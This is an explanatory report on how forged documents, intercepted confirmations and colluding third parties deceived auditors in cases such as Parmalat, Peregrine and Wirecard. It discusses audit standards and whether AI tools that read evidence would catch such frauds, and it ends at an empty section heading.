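# Forged Evidence and AI Auditors: How Fabricated Documents and Confirmations Deceive Reviewers, and What Independent Verification Can Do

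## How auditors use evidence, and where AI now does the work

In an audit of financial statements, an outside accountant examines an organisation's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free from serious misstatement. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. But the auditor gets most of the documents, data and explanations from the organisation being audited, which can deceive the auditor by altering a bank statement or getting an outsider to vouch for money that does not exist. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion of reported bank balances missing. AI systems now read some of this evidence, and it is an open question whether they are easier or harder to fool than people.

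Two bodies write most of the rules on how auditors must handle evidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the International Standards on Auditing, or ISAs, which many countries adopt with small changes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States.

### One bank balance, from the accounts to the opinion

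Suppose a manufacturer's accounts show €40 million in a bank account at 31 December. With that line, the company makes several claims, which auditors call assertions. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, sorts assertions into five categories. Existence means that the money was there on that date. Completeness means that the accounts leave nothing out, such as an overdraft at another bank. Valuation means that the amount is right, and rights and obligations means that the money belongs to the company. Presentation means that the accounts describe the money properly, for instance by not calling it cash if the company cannot withdraw it.

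The auditor usually begins with the company's own cash ledger and its reconciliation, a schedule explaining any difference between the ledger and the bank's figure. Recalculating the schedule catches arithmetic errors. The finance department can provide the bank statement as a PDF, and the treasurer can answer questions about the account, although under the US standard answers from company staff are never enough by themselves. The auditor can also bypass the company, either by obtaining a reply directly from the bank, called a confirmation, or through direct access, which means reading the bank's record at its source through access the company does not control.

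How strong a piece of evidence is depends on the assertion being tested. A bank's reply that the account held €40 million is good evidence of existence. It is poor evidence of completeness, because a bank that answers about one account need not mention a loan the auditor never asked about. The reply may also omit whether the company has pledged the money to a lender. According to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor evidence. Twelve monthly statements from the same finance department, for example, add little if the doubt is about that department.

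If the ledger, the statement and the bank's reply agree, and nothing else contradicts them, the auditor concludes that the balance is fairly stated. If they disagree, the auditor has to do the work needed to resolve the difference and then consider what it means for the rest of the audit. The final opinion is based on many such conclusions.

### How sure, and about how much

Auditors aim for reasonable assurance, which the IAASB's fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), describes as high but not absolute. According to the standard, an auditor is more likely to miss fraud than error, and more likely to miss fraud by management than by other employees, because managers can manipulate the records and override the controls that would stop their subordinates. It adds that these limits do not excuse settling for less than persuasive evidence. Auditors also lack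 an investigator's legal powers to seize documents or interrogate people.

The opinion is also limited to material misstatements, meaning those that one could reasonably expect to change the decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors set a working threshold early in the audit, and a common rule of thumb is around 5 per cent of pre-tax profit. For a manufacturer earning €30 million before tax, the threshold would be €1.5 million, so a fictitious €40 million balance is material and a misplaced €900 invoice is not. Size isn't the only test. A small theft by a chief executive may matter a good deal, because it casts doubt on everything else they have told the auditor.

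A company may have three bank accounts and 100,000 sales invoices. The auditor can examine all three accounts but will normally test only some of the invoices. One way to do this is sampling, which means examining part of a population to judge the whole. An auditor may instead pick out large or suspicious items, but then cannot project the results onto the rest. The PCAOB also allows auditors to test every item, for example when software can do the test effectively, and this is one of the attractions of AI. Testing every invoice removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample but does not address the risk that the invoices are false.

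Auditors are supposed to do all this with professional scepticism. The IAASB's staff paper *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) repeats the standard definition, which is "a questioning mind", alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence. This falls short of suspicion. When the board revised its fraud standard, some respondents asked for a "suspicious mindset" and for verbs such as "challenge". The board declined, according to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), because it did not want to blur the line between an ordinary audit and a forensic one, which investigates suspected wrongdoing.

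### Why some evidence ranks above other evidence

Auditors have a conventional ranking of evidence, and each step in it has a reason that bears on forgery.

Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company ranks above evidence from inside it. The company has a stake in the answer and the outsider normally has none, so a false answer from outside requires either successful impersonation or collusion (secret cooperation between the company and the outsider). Evidence the auditor obtains directly ranks above evidence passed along by others, since every intermediary has a chance to change it. Originals rank above copies because copying can hide an alteration, and the reliability of a scan depends on who controlled the scanning. A company's internal records deserve more trust when its controls over them work, for example when the person who pays suppliers cannot also edit the bank file.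 This last criterion is the weakest against management fraud, because managers can override controls.

Applied to the €40 million, the ranking looks like this.

| Evidence of the balance | How it reaches the auditor | What would make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the cash ledger | The company writes it and supplies it | Someone inside records a false figure |
| Bank statement as a PDF | The bank issues it and the company forwards it | Someone inside alters or invents the file |
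| Reply to a confirmation request | The bank sends it to the auditor | The audited party secretly controls the channel, or someone at the bank lies |
| Bank record read by direct access | The auditor reads it at the source | The supposed source is an imitation, or the bank's own record is false |

Deception gets harder further down the table but remains possible in every row, and the standard introduces its ranking with the words "in general".

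The PDF in the second row is harder to classify because it came from outside the company but was held by the company before the auditor received it. A new paragraph of the US standard, .10A, covers this case. When a company passes on electronic information that it received from outside, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must then test either the information for modifications or the company's controls over it. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), inspectors will not object to the absence of separate testing if the auditor has concluded that there is no more than a remote possibility of a modification that makes the information unreliable. This concession is sensible for a low-risk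 shipping note, but a competent forgery is meant to lead the auditor to that conclusion, so skipping the tests is safe only if the auditor has assessed the risk correctly.

### The old permission to accept records as genuine

For years, the international fraud standard stated that auditors "may accept records and documents as genuine" unless they had reason to believe otherwise. This was practical because an audit involves thousands of documents, most of them genuine, and auditors have no training in document forensics. Under the US standard, auditors likewise are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must respond if something suggests that a document is not authentic.

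ISA 240 (Revised) drops the sentence. The board approved the standard unanimously in March 2025, and it applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, that means the 2027 accounts. Singapore's accountancy body has issued its own version with the same effective date, according to ISCA's *Technical Highlights*.

The change is smaller than it looks. Paragraph 22 keeps an existing duty to investigate further if conditions lead the auditor to believe that a record may not be authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without disclosing it. The explanatory material now lists examples of these conditions, such as duplicated serial numbers, unexpected logos or addresses, fonts that differ from the issuer's other documents, and a file last edited after its supposed completion. It also suggests responses, such as confirming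 with the third party or using authentication software, but says that the auditor need not perform procedures specifically designed to find these conditions. Most of the listed signs indicate careless work, so a forger who gets the fonts and serial numbers right may never trigger the duty unless the document's content looks implausible to someone who knows the business.

The permission remains in the explanatory text of ISA 200, which sets out the auditor's overall objectives, so the staff paper on scepticism calls the deleted sentence potentially redundant. Commenters on the draft disagreed about the deletion. Accounting firms and professional bodies feared that it would seem to widen auditors' responsibility for authenticity, while regulators thought it too timid and wanted the ISA 200 wording removed as well. According to IAASB staff, the board left the ISA 200 wording to a separate project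 on audit evidence.

Other parts of the revised standard may have more effect in practice. The standard no longer refers to the auditor's past experience of management's honesty, so that each audit starts with a "fresh pair of eyes". It requires auditors to stay alert for signs of fraud throughout the audit, and to design their fraud procedures without a bias towards evidence that supports management. A forged document usually has to fit with other records and with what people say about it, so an auditor who looks for contradictions has some chance of detecting the forgery even when the document is flawless.

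### What the 2026 draft of ISA 500 would add

The IAASB (2026) published the proposals from that separate project, including a new version of ISA 500, the general standard on audit evidence, on 5 August 2026. Comments are due by 15 December. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, whereas now they only have to consider them. The draft names five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would decide which attributes matter for their purpose and would have to obtain evidence about reliability, by testing the controls over the information or in some other way.

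The revised fraud standard says authenticity depends on whether the stated source produced the information and had the authority to do so, and whether anyone has inappropriately altered it since. An authentic document can still be inaccurate. If an authorised bank employee lies in a letter, for example, the letter is authentic, and inspecting it will not reveal the lie.

The draft would also delete the "accept as genuine" wording from ISA 200, as the regulators had asked, but it keeps the firms' protection against having to authenticate everything by saying that auditors need not consider the authenticity of every record. The default would shift from trusting records unless something looks wrong towards judging which ones need support. In *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, expects clearer judgements about evidence but also extra work on some audits,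 with proportionately higher costs for small practices.

None of this is in force. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024–2027* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2027 for a final standard, and the draft proposes roughly 18 months between approval and application. On that timetable, the new rules would first cover periods beginning around the middle of 2029.

### Compliance reviews and SOC 2 reports

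A compliance review checks whether an organisation or product meets a particular law, standard or contract, whereas a financial audit checks whether the accounts give a fair picture. The compliance reviewer may be an accounting firm, a certification body, a customer's security team or a regulator, and the rules on evidence vary accordingly. The reviewer often gives a verdict on each requirement, and a materiality threshold in euros makes little sense for a requirement such as two-factor login for staff.

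The evidence also differs, consisting largely of policies, screenshots, system settings, access logs and training records, nearly all of which come from the organisation under review. An auditor can confirm a bank balance with the bank, but there may be no outside party who can confirm that managers reviewed access rights every quarter. The more reliable kinds of evidence are therefore often unavailable.

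A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is the best-known product of this kind of work for technology suppliers. The framework belongs to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically several months. Customers ask for the report so that they don't have to inspect the supplier themselves.

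Suppose a company says that it cuts off departing employees' access within a day. The accountant selects names from a list of leavers and compares their departure dates with the access logs. The company supplies both the list and the logs. If it has left a name off the list, the accountant can test the other names perfectly and still miss that the omitted person's access wasn't cut off in time. This is why auditing standards put so much emphasis on the completeness of company-supplied information.

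### What AI systems do in audits now

From here on, "AI auditor" means an AI system that reads evidence and reaches or drafts an audit or compliance judgement. Few systems yet do this from start to finish in the settings that regulators describe, and more often AI does part of the work.

The IAASB's *Technology Position Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) reports that several firms have recently begun to use AI based on neural networks in their assurance work, and that it is hard to see how some of these systems reach their outputs. Large firms tend to build their own tools, while small firms tend to buy them from vendors who disclose little about how they work. The law firm DAC Beachcroft also describes a move from experiments to live audits, while much of the wider market waits to see what happens. Agents are at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial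 Reporting Council (FRC), issued what it called the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. The FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), says that firms are adopting both kinds of tool quickly, but the FRC's head of regulatory standards described agentic AI as "expected to follow".

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes the tasks that each kind of component performs. Software components load documents, convert scanned pages into text and extract data. Rule-based components, an older kind of automation that needs no language model, match and validate records, for example by checking that an invoice agrees with an order and a delivery. Language models then summarise, reason about the material, draft text or criticise a draft. In an agentic system, a model also acts as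 an orchestrator, interpreting the goal, planning the steps and combining the results, with some freedom to decide how.

Two worked examples show how these tasks fit together. Both concern a hypothetical firm, so they indicate what the regulator considers reasonable practice, not what any firm has installed. In the first, a model summarises a company's board minutes meeting by meeting, looks for themes across the year and cites the passage behind each point, but the auditor must still read the minutes. In the second, a tool extracts terms from sales contracts that may signal risk, such as refunds or contingent payments. It assesses the less clear-cut terms with a separate prompt for each, then computes a risk score for every contract. A human auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. The tool can pass doubtful cases to a person, which the FRC counts as some agentic behaviour,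 but it works within a workflow that people designed.

In both examples the human auditor remains accountable, as the standards require, even though the software can influence the outcome. In the contract example, the software decides which contracts a person will examine closely, so a contract that reads as routine may get no further human attention.

The guidance's two examples of these tools deal mostly with the risk of misreading. A summary might omit, distort or invent something, and a contract tool might extract the wrong terms, misjudge them or weight them badly. Elsewhere the guidance warns that misleading source information can lead to deficient output, and it says its examples leave out some relevant risks. But neither example covers a contract that the company forged, or minutes of a meeting that never took place. A tool could extract every term of a forged contract correctly,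 cite each one to the right clause and give the contract a low risk score.

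## Forged documents and intercepted confirmations

Without bribing anyone, a company can convince its auditor that it has money it does not have. It can give the auditor a forged document, or it can intercept the auditor's letter to an outsider, such as a bank, and send back its own reply. In both cases, the bank is honest and unaware of the deception.

Forged documents and intercepted confirmations differ in how the auditor believes the evidence arrived. An auditor who gets a forged bank statement from the finance department knows that the company has handled it and can discount it accordingly. An intercepted confirmation is one where the request or the reply passes through a channel that the audited party secretly controls. The auditor believes the reply came directly from the bank, so they trust it more than anything the company could supply and have little reason to ask again. The reply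 may itself be a forged document, which the auditor then trusts more than if the company had supplied it openly.

Neither deception needs an accomplice outside the company, unlike the fraud at Wirecard, where outsiders vouched for the missing money.

### Cantor Group V: altered title policies

Cantor Group V, a company in Newport Beach, California, borrowed from a bank against property loans it had made or bought. Its credit line started at $20 million in 2017 and grew to $100 million. In June 2026 federal prosecutors charged Mahender Makhijani, who they say controls Cantor, with bank fraud. According to The Real Deal's *Embattled OC real estate investor pleads not guilty to $100M bank fraud* (2026), he pleaded not guilty on 6 July to that charge and to a second charge of making a false statement to a bank, and his trial was set for 11 August. The account below is the government's allegation.

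*Affidavit* (Kwok, 2026), the sworn statement that supported the arrest, sets out most of the evidence. Koon Hong Kwok is a special agent for the inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Kwok calls the lender "Bank #1", which Insurance Journal (2026) identifies as Western Alliance.

The bank's protection depended on being paid before other creditors. A lien is a creditor's legal claim on a property, and if the borrower defaults, the holder of the first lien is paid first. A second lien can be worth much less because the first creditor may take most of the proceeds. The loan agreement therefore let Cantor pledge only loans secured by first liens. By the third quarter of 2024, the bank wanted proof in the form of title insurance policies, which insure a lender's claim on a property and state where that claim ranks. The bank's staff, acting as compliance reviewers, checked whether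 Cantor was meeting the contract by reading policies that Cantor had supplied.

A former employee told investigators that he uploaded ten false policies to the bank's file-sharing site, two on 26 September 2024, two on 15 October and six on 3 April 2025. The bank renewed the $100 million facility on 28 October 2024, after the first four uploads. According to the IRS's arrest announcement, *Orange County man arrested on federal criminal complaint alleging he defrauded bank* (2026), Makhijani or a subordinate edited the policies in Adobe software so that a Cantor company appeared to hold the first lien, then edited or removed the metadata, for example by printing the altered policies and scanning them.

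Metadata is information stored in a file about the file itself, such as which program produced it and when it was last saved. If an insurer issues a PDF in March and someone edits it in September, the file may contain a trace of the edit. Printing and scanning the edited document creates a new file, with metadata that describes the scan and an image in place of the text. The revised international fraud standard lists a file last edited after its supposed completion as a warning sign, but this means very little for a scan. Scans of genuine documents are also dated later than the originals, and people in property lending scan documents all the time.

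The bank had other warnings. By late 2024 its own checks disagreed with Cantor's papers about who held which lien. According to Kwok, Makhijani offered excuses on several calls. On 16 December the employee sent a spreadsheet with a column of explanations, some of them false. He says Makhijani dictated them word for word. Cantor presented the conflicts as clerical matters that would clear up over time. The bank's portfolio manager told investigators that the bank had found these explanations satisfactory but had asked for supporting documents, which never came. In February 2025 bank staff visited Cantor's office to collect the missing papers and said they wanted to end the relationship, two months before the last six false policies arrived.

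The forgeries don't seem to have fully convinced the bank, but they may not have needed to. The employee said the spreadsheet gave Cantor more time, and the loan stayed in place. Most of the $100 million credit line, which had an outstanding balance of $98,643,500 in August 2025, predated the alleged forgeries. The headline figure therefore reflects existing debt that the false policies protected more than new money they obtained. The bank's chief credit officer said the bank would have demanded full repayment if it had known the true lien positions.

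That month, about eleven months after the first upload, the bank asked the title insurers for the policies. The insurers' versions differed from Cantor's, and the bank sued within days or weeks.

The comparison is the strongest part of the government's case as Kwok presents it, because it does not depend on the former employee, who spoke under a promise that prosecutors would not use his information against him. But it shows only that someone altered the policies. The evidence that Makhijani altered them or had them altered comes largely from the employee, whose claim that he watched Makhijani edit the first few can be tested at trial.

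Kwok also records a less direct kind of forgery. The employee says that when the bank began to require property appraisals, Makhijani set target values, and if an appraiser came back with a different figure, the employee adjusted the rent rolls (lists of tenants and what they pay). He believes he sent five to ten false rent rolls to appraisers or brokers. Such an appraisal is authentic but based on false inputs, so getting a copy directly from the appraiser would not expose the problem.

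An AI auditor given the same uploads would have converted each scan to text, extracted the insured party, the property and the lien position, and matched them to the schedule of pledged loans. The details would have matched because the documents had been altered to make them match. A metadata check would have found an ordinary scan. Software would have had a better chance of detecting the fraud from the conflict between the policies and the bank's own checks. A rule that kept every conflict open until a document arrived from outside Cantor would have stopped the policies from counting as proof. A language model asked only whether the December explanations were plausible might have closed the items, since clerical delays in recording liens happen. The bank's staff also found the explanations satisfactory, but they kept asking for supporting documents.

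### Parmalat: a letter from Bank of America

The bank in the Cantor case could have avoided the problem by asking the insurers at the start. The auditors of Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, did try to check with an outside party.

Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary of Parmalat, claimed to hold €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America at the end of 2002. Grant Thornton's Italian member firm audited Bonlat, while Deloitte audited the group. Grant Thornton asked the bank to confirm the balance and in March 2003 received a letter on Bank of America's letterhead that did so. The account did not exist, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission described the confirmation as a forgery when it sued Parmalat at the end of December 2003.

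According to press accounts from the time, the auditors' request went out through Parmalat's own mail, so the company could stop it before it reached the bank. People inside Parmalat then made a reply letter with a scanned bank logo and ran it through a fax machine. Faxing blurred the joins and made the page look like the genuine correspondence offices were used to receiving, roughly as printing and scanning allegedly did for Cantor's title policies.

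The forged letter went undetected for about nine months, though investigators traced false accounting at the group back more than a decade. A payment problem led to the fraud's exposure, rather than further examination of the letter. In early December 2003 Parmalat had trouble repaying a €150 million bond despite reporting billions in cash. Bank of America then stated that Bonlat had no such account, and Parmalat was insolvent within days. Italian courts later convicted its founder, Calisto Tanzi.

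Given a scan of the letter, an AI auditor would have extracted the account holder, date and amount and matched them to Bonlat's ledger. It could also have compared the logo and layout with other letters from the bank, but a careful forgery can pass that test. It might have been more useful for reviewing the group's accounts as a whole, because a company with almost €4 billion in the bank has little reason to keep selling bonds. Some financial analysts had already asked about this before the collapse, and a model that reads the debt notes alongside the cash figure can flag the same inconsistency. But auditors use confirmations from major banks to settle this kind of doubt, so the letter could have resolved the matter as soon as the model flagged it.

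### Peregrine Financial: the bank's address was a post box

A company can intercept an auditor's letter in its mailroom only if the auditor uses that mailroom. Russell Wasendorf, the founder of Peregrine Financial Group, had a method that worked even when auditors mailed the request themselves.

Peregrine was a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa. US futures brokers must keep customers' money separate from their own, and outside accountants and the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, checked Peregrine's customer account at U.S. Bank. Wasendorf forged the bank's statements with ordinary office software, scanners and printers, and made sure only he received the genuine ones. The forged statements gave the bank's address as a Cedar Falls post office box that he had rented. When an auditor mailed a confirmation form there, Wasendorf collected it, typed in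 the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed it back.

The auditors controlled the posting of the request and received the reply by mail from the address they had written to. But they had taken that address from a bank statement that Peregrine supplied. Although a confirmation ranks above a bank statement as evidence, this one depended on the statement and could be no more reliable than it was.

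According to the confession Wasendorf left, the fraud had lasted nearly twenty years. By the end, customers were missing more than $215 million. The yearly checks had not helped because each request went to the same box.

In 2012 the NFA switched to confirming balances electronically, through a service that had itself verified who could answer for each bank, so the address on Peregrine's statements no longer mattered. Wasendorf had to authorise U.S. Bank to respond. On 9 July 2012, when the NFA was about to learn the true balance, he attempted suicide and left the signed confession. The federal futures regulator sued the next day, alleging that Peregrine had reported more than $220 million at the bank when the account held about $5 million. Wasendorf pleaded guilty, and in January 2013 a judge sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

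Drafting and tracking confirmation requests is routine work and easy to automate. An AI auditor with Peregrine's file would have copied the bank's address from the latest statement into the form and matched the returned figure to the ledger. Because the address on the statement was false, the request would have gone to Wasendorf. The same system might have noticed the discrepancy if it had web access and an instruction to compare the address with one that the bank published. Someone would still have had to pursue the finding, because large organisations use post boxes for some of their mail and a different address can have an innocent explanation.

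### The Brahmbhatt companies: lookalike email domains

Moving to an electronic channel exposed Peregrine because the new channel determined who received the confirmation requests. Ordinary email, though also electronic, lacks this protection. A group of lenders says that email let a borrower deceive them about hundreds of millions of dollars.

Bankim Brahmbhatt owns a group of telecom companies, including Broadband Telecom and Bridgevoice. They combined wholesale internet telephony with financing based on receivables, the sums that customers owe on unpaid invoices. HPS Investment Partners, a private credit firm that BlackRock bought for $12 billion, and the French bank BNP Paribas lent to one of his companies, Carriox Capital, against such receivables. The receivables supposedly came from some of the world's largest telecom operators, and HPS took the riskiest part of the financing, according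 to Bloomberg Government's *Credit Fraud Fears Loom After BlackRock’s HPS Zeros Out Bad Loan* (2025).

Reports of the sum vary because they measure different things. HPS says it lent over $400 million against receivables that appear to be fake, according to a Financial Times report cited in Biswa's *BlackRock unit flags possible $400m fraud*. The lenders together claim that the companies owe them more than $500 million. The International Factoring Association's *Carriox Capital and the Cost of Overlooked Due Diligence* notes that the bankruptcy filings list over $552 million of secured debt.

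Brahmbhatt's lawyer told the Wall Street Journal that his client disputes the fraud allegations, according to Republic World's (2025) summary of the Journal's report. The account of the emails and invoices below is therefore the lenders' version.

A lender that advances money against an invoice wants to know that the customer exists and agrees that it owes the money. Here the evidence included emails that appeared to come from the customers. According to Trade Treasury Payments, a trade finance publication, some came from domains that resembled but did not match the customers' official ones. The domain is the part of an email address after the @ sign, and anyone can register an unused one. A message from such an address can carry the right company name, logo and job title, and a reply goes to whoever registered the domain, much as mail sent to Wasendorf's post box went to him.

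Longport's *After Jefferies, did BlackRock also suffer?*, an item on an investor news feed, gives the broadest version of the claim. It reports that every email used to verify the company's invoices over the previous two years was forged, and that false customer contracts went back to 2018. Longport was relaying other media, and no court is known to have tested at trial the claim that every email was forged, so the extent of the alleged forgery is less certain than its method. If the contracts were also false, they may have helped the emails pass, because a reviewer who looked up a customer's contact details in a forged contract could have found the same lookalike domain there and concluded that the email was genuine.

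In 2025, the lenders noticed inconsistencies in Carriox's documents and contacted the named customers directly. Several reportedly replied that they did not recognise the transactions. Alter Domus, the lenders' agent, sued in Delaware in August 2025, and companies in the group filed for bankruptcy that month and again in October.

Over a year later, the bankruptcy investigation is still trying to establish what the companies' records contain. Bankai Infotech, an Indian outsourcing firm with links to Brahmbhatt, has access to Broadband Telecom's servers and keeps its emails and customer data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Telco Company Accused of Fraud by HPS Seeks to Subpoena Vendor* (2025). The restructuring officer now running the company has asked for a court's help in obtaining them. A case tracker, ElevenFlo, reported in June 2026 that the officer was also examining whether servers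 had been wiped, as well as between $446 million and $641 million of purported bad-debt write-offs, all dated 1 June 2025. Companies write off bad debts when real customers fail to pay, but a write-off would also remove an invented customer from the books, and the investigators have yet to establish which happened here. Panamax, an affiliated company, alleges that the investigators copied its servers without authority and wants more than $10 million in damages.

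In its latest order, dated 25 September 2026, the court gave the companies until March 2027, or May for two of them, to propose a plan for their debts, according to ElevenFlo's *Broadband Telecom Wins Third Plan Exclusivity Extension Into 2027*. The companies had asked for time to verify their own books, records and operations independently. The court did not decide in that order whether the receivables were real. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were conducting a criminal investigation into at least two of the companies and Brahmbhatt, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Telecom Companies That Borrowed From BlackRock’s HPS* (2025).

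This is the case where an AI auditor had the best chance of outperforming a person given the same inputs. It would have read each email, checked the customer, invoice number and amount against the list of receivables, and found that they matched. But it could also have compared the sender's domain, character by character, with the customer's official one. Lookalike domains fool readers who only glance at them, and ordinary software can quickly run an exact comparison on every message without a language model.

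The comparison works only if the system receives the original message with its sender information and gets the official domain from a source other than the borrower. A PDF printout may show only a display name, and whoever makes the printout can change it. If the system takes the domain from the borrower's customer list or contracts, it may compare the lookalike domain with itself and report a match.

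### The appearance of the reply and the identity of the replier

Parmalat's and Peregrine's auditors, and the lenders in the Brahmbhatt case if their account is right, all sought confirmation from outside the company, which is better practice than relying on the company's documents alone. They then checked that the reply looked right, with the expected letterhead, signature or company name and figures that agreed with the books, but they did not establish who had sent it.

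The figures were particularly weak evidence of who had sent the confirmations. Both an honest bank and a forger would produce the match to the cent that naturally reassures an auditor, because the person who kept the false ledger knew the figure better than anyone. A mismatch would have been informative, but none of the forgers had any reason to supply one.

Confirming a respondent's identity depends on how the auditor got the address. At Peregrine, the address came from the forged statements. At Parmalat, the address may well have been right, but the company handled the letter on its way there. In the Brahmbhatt case, the lenders say that some of the addresses belonged to impostors. Auditing standards already call for auditors to keep control of confirmation requests, but Peregrine shows that an auditor can control the mailing and still send the request to an address supplied by the forger.

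Inspecting documents can still catch forgeries. These cases became large because the forgeries survived inspection, and clumsy ones that auditors catch early rarely make the news. In these cases, the decisive evidence came from the supposed issuer or customer, reached through a channel that the audited party did not control. Western Alliance got it from the title insurers, and HPS and its fellow lenders got it from the telecom operators. At Peregrine, the prospect of a genuine answer was enough to expose the fraud.

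An AI auditor can take that route only if its designers provide it. Many document systems convert letters and emails to plain text before a language model reads them, and the conversion can discard the envelope, the full sender address and the record of how the message travelled. The model then receives only the wording and figures, which a forger controls most easily. Even if it reads them correctly, it can record a confirmation from a bank that never received the request.

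## Third parties who lie for the audited party

An auditor can look up the right address, send the request without the company handling it, and get an authentic reply from the right person, yet still confirm money that does not exist. This happens when that person has agreed to lie in the reply.

Auditors usually trust outside evidence because the outsider has no stake in the answer, but a colluding outsider does have one. Comparing email domains or looking up a bank's postal address can reveal an impostor, but not a colluding trustee or bank clerk, whose address and signature are real. To discover the lie, the auditor needs a reason to distrust that person, or evidence from somebody else. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had several reasons for distrust by 2017 but did not get the decisive evidence until June 2020.

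### Wirecard's partners and the missing cash

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments for online merchants. It said it referred some merchants to three partner firms (Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in the Philippines and Senjo in Singapore) because it lacked a local licence or because the merchants sold things like gambling and pornography. The partners supposedly handled the payments and owed Wirecard a commission.

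Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021) gives the most detailed account of how EY audited this business. A team led by the accountant Martin Wambach wrote it for a German parliamentary inquiry. The team had one month, relied only on EY's written audit files, and did not judge any audit as a whole.

Under the contracts, the partners had to pay each commission after six to nine months. Wirecard also promised to cover certain losses on the merchants' business and had to put up security for that promise. In practice, the partners kept the commissions as the security. Wirecard recorded the income immediately but would receive cash only if the retained money exceeded the security required. If a partner owed €30 million in commissions and the required security rose by €30 million in the same period, Wirecard would report the €30 million as earned and receive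 no cash. The required security kept growing with the reported business, so the partners had to pay little or no cash.

The arrangement made missing cash look like prudent risk management, but EY's files contained some oddities. The auditors noted that the contracts with all three partners were identical. The working papers for each year from 2015 to 2018 repeated, word for word, management's assurance that it had identified no liability risks, even though the security was supposed to cover such risks. The partners did not have to keep Wirecard's money in a separate account. To check that the partners had not spent it, Wirecard's executives asked them, and kept no formal record of the answers. In March 2016, ten experienced auditors wrote or approved a memo accepting the accounting treatment, although some reviewed only parts of it.

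Some support for the memo came from outside Wirecard. When EY visited Al Alam in March 2015, managers there confirmed that the partners kept commissions as security. If the partner business was invented, as German prosecutors allege, the managers gave EY a false confirmation in person. Wambach's team found no contracts between partners and merchants in the files, nor any between partners and their banks.

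### The trustee in Singapore

Wirecard later said that much of the retained money was in escrow, meaning that a neutral party was holding it until agreed conditions were met. The supposedly neutral party was Citadelle Corporate Services, a Singapore accounting firm whose director was R. Shanmugaratnam.

*Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports the prosecution's account of the first letters. On 23 February 2016, EY followed proper audit procedure by asking Citadelle to confirm the balance of every account it held for Wirecard at the end of 2015. In March, Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, sent Shanmugaratnam draft wording for the reply. Shanmugaratnam put it on Citadelle's letterhead and emailed three letters to EY on 29 March. The letters described three escrow accounts with balances ranging from €30 million to more than €66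 million, but Citadelle held none of the money. EY acknowledged the letters the same day.

EY asked Citadelle and got its answer from Citadelle itself, whereas Parmalat's auditors received a forged reply. Other letters went to Wirecard. In May 2016 Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran a Wirecard subsidiary in Dubai, asked for a letter to the group's Irish subsidiary about a further €41.5 million and supplied the text. Shanmugaratnam emailed the finished letters to Bellenhaus, so any auditor who saw them later was relying on papers that had passed through the company.

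Shanmugaratnam issued 13 false letters between March 2016 and April 2018, covering about €1.1 billion. A Singapore court convicted him in September 2025 and sentenced him to ten years in prison in January 2026. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026), the court found that he intended to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or their auditors, and that he wanted to keep his business relationship with Marsalek, Bellenhaus and the British businessman James Henry O'Sullivan. The court also convicted O'Sullivan of instigating five of the letters and sentenced him to six and a half years.

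O'Sullivan was a valuable client of Citadelle. According to Alkhatib, it provided company-secretary services to 30 of his companies, including Senjo Group. Senjo was also one of Wirecard's three partners, so Citadelle, the supposedly neutral trustee, was earning fees from a firm whose business was said to have produced some of the money.

Shanmugaratnam's brother also signed letters to Wirecard, as sole director of another Singapore company. He pleaded guilty to failing to use reasonable diligence and received four weeks in prison, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024). A confirmation can therefore mislead an auditor when its signer is careless, even if the signer does not intend to deceive anyone.

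An escrow agent normally keeps the money in a bank, so EY could have asked the bank as well. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not checked directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank where the money was supposed to be, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, Wambach wrote in an addendum to his report that Wirecard's data was too coarse to check individual partner transactions in the 2018 audit. He added that EY appeared to have validated the revenue "only indirectly", through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. So the same few firms vouched for both the sales and the cash those sales had supposedly produced.

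### The warning from India

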